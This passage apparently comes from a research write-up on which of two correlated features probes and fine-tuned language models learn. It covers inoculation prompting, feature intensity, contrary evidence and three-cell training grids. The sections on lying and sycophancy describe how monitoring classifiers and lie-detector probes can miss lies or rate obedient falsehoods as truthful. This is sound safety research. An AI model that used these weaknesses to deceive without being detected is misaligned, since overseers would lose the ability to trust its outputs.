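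In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) named the competing feature in an instruction during training. Unlike inoculation with counterexamples, this leaves the training labels unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews, where the ones mentioning ambiance always had high sentiment scores and the others had low ones. During training, they told the model to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance. They then removed that instruction for the test, where the correlation was reversed. The best version of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation.

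Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse. The more strongly a prompt made the original model use the ambiance cue, the better it tended to protect the fine-tuned model, with a correlation of 0.90 across the prompts tested. This is plausibly because an instruction that already leads the model to use ambiance leaves less error for gradient descent to reduce by teaching the model to use it in general. The reviews carried tags listing the concepts they mentioned, which made the misleading cue unusually easy to find, but the method also worked without tags.

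### Stronger signals and contrary evidence

The feature-strength researchers also made losing features more intense. For example, a passage about ocean tides might contain a dramatic falsehood in every sentence instead of one false claim. They could do this for 33 of the 37 features.

The change moved the probe's margin towards the losing feature by 0.22 nats on average and changed the winner in one contest out of 663. It moved the fine-tuned model's margin by 3.7 nats on average across 380 pairs. In close contests, the shift was 6.7 nats and the winner changed in 58% of cases. Decisive contests, with margins of 10 to 30 nats, generally kept the same winner.

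This result counts against the idea that a more obvious feature must be easier for a probe to extract. A person would identify the tide passage as false much more easily than a passage with one small error. The activation account is consistent with the result if the extra falsehoods barely change the average activation, but then how obvious a feature is to a reader would be a poor guide to how easily a probe can extract it.

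Contrary evidence had a larger effect. The researchers added passages on which the features disagreed and labelled them according to the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of these passages rather than their share of the data. Marty and colleagues' compression account leads to much the same prediction.

Another experiment added an entire third cell of the grid to the training data. If code is the intended feature and language is the competitor, the training data then contains Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, so Spanish alone is not enough for label X. Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats and produced correct answers on the missing cell, English code, in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the original difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and it barely helped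 against leetspeak.

Three cells are still consistent with the "both features" rule that Lovering and colleagues' networks adopted. Here, a network following that rule would answer X only when a passage is both Spanish and code, so it would get English code wrong.

### Lying and sycophancy

The low strength of lying and sycophancy matters to developers who train classifiers to monitor AI systems. If every example of lying in the training set also shares an easier feature, the classifier may learn that feature and miss lies that lack it. Most failures in the three-cell experiment involved safety-related behavior such as lying.

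A reply counted as sycophantic in this study if it accepted a user's false claim, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model may be unable to recognise many false claims. Low strength could therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as a preference for other features. Results from the larger Qwen3.6-27B partly fit this explanation. All the safety-related features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all, though the others generally remained weak. Naming the intended feature also worked quite well at this size, even for lying, but the probe improved less.

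Existing lie detectors show a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on cases where telling the truth conflicted with following instructions. For example, they asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but disobedient, with "[11]", which is false but obedient. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful. The researchers then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. This probe separated the answers perfectly on this test. Truth was therefore readable from the activations, but the earlier probes had learned something else that accompanied it.

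### How much weight the scores can bear

The strengths come from training data in which two features always agree. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, though even a few examples in which the concepts differ can make separation possible in theory. In their experiments with sentiment, subject, tense and voice, probes identified each concept about equally well until the correlation between two of them passed 0.5, and then got worse. Features in ordinary datasets are often only partly correlated, so the feature a network adopts when two always agree may not be the one it adopts when they sometimes differ.

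Nearly all the contests also used classifiers. In a smaller set of tests, the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for instance by writing cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When the two features in a pair clearly differed in strength, the behavior followed the same feature as the classifier had. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which they list as a subject for further work, along with models that act rather than classify.

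An automated research system and an AI coding assistant carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is correct at around 80%. Their main concern is the passages Claude Haiku generated, which they only spot-checked. Haiku may have expressed some features more forcefully than others, and a feature's score would then partly reflect the writing. The intensity experiments suggest that this could change which feature the model adopts in fine-tuning when two features are closely matched, but would rarely do so when one is clearly stronger.
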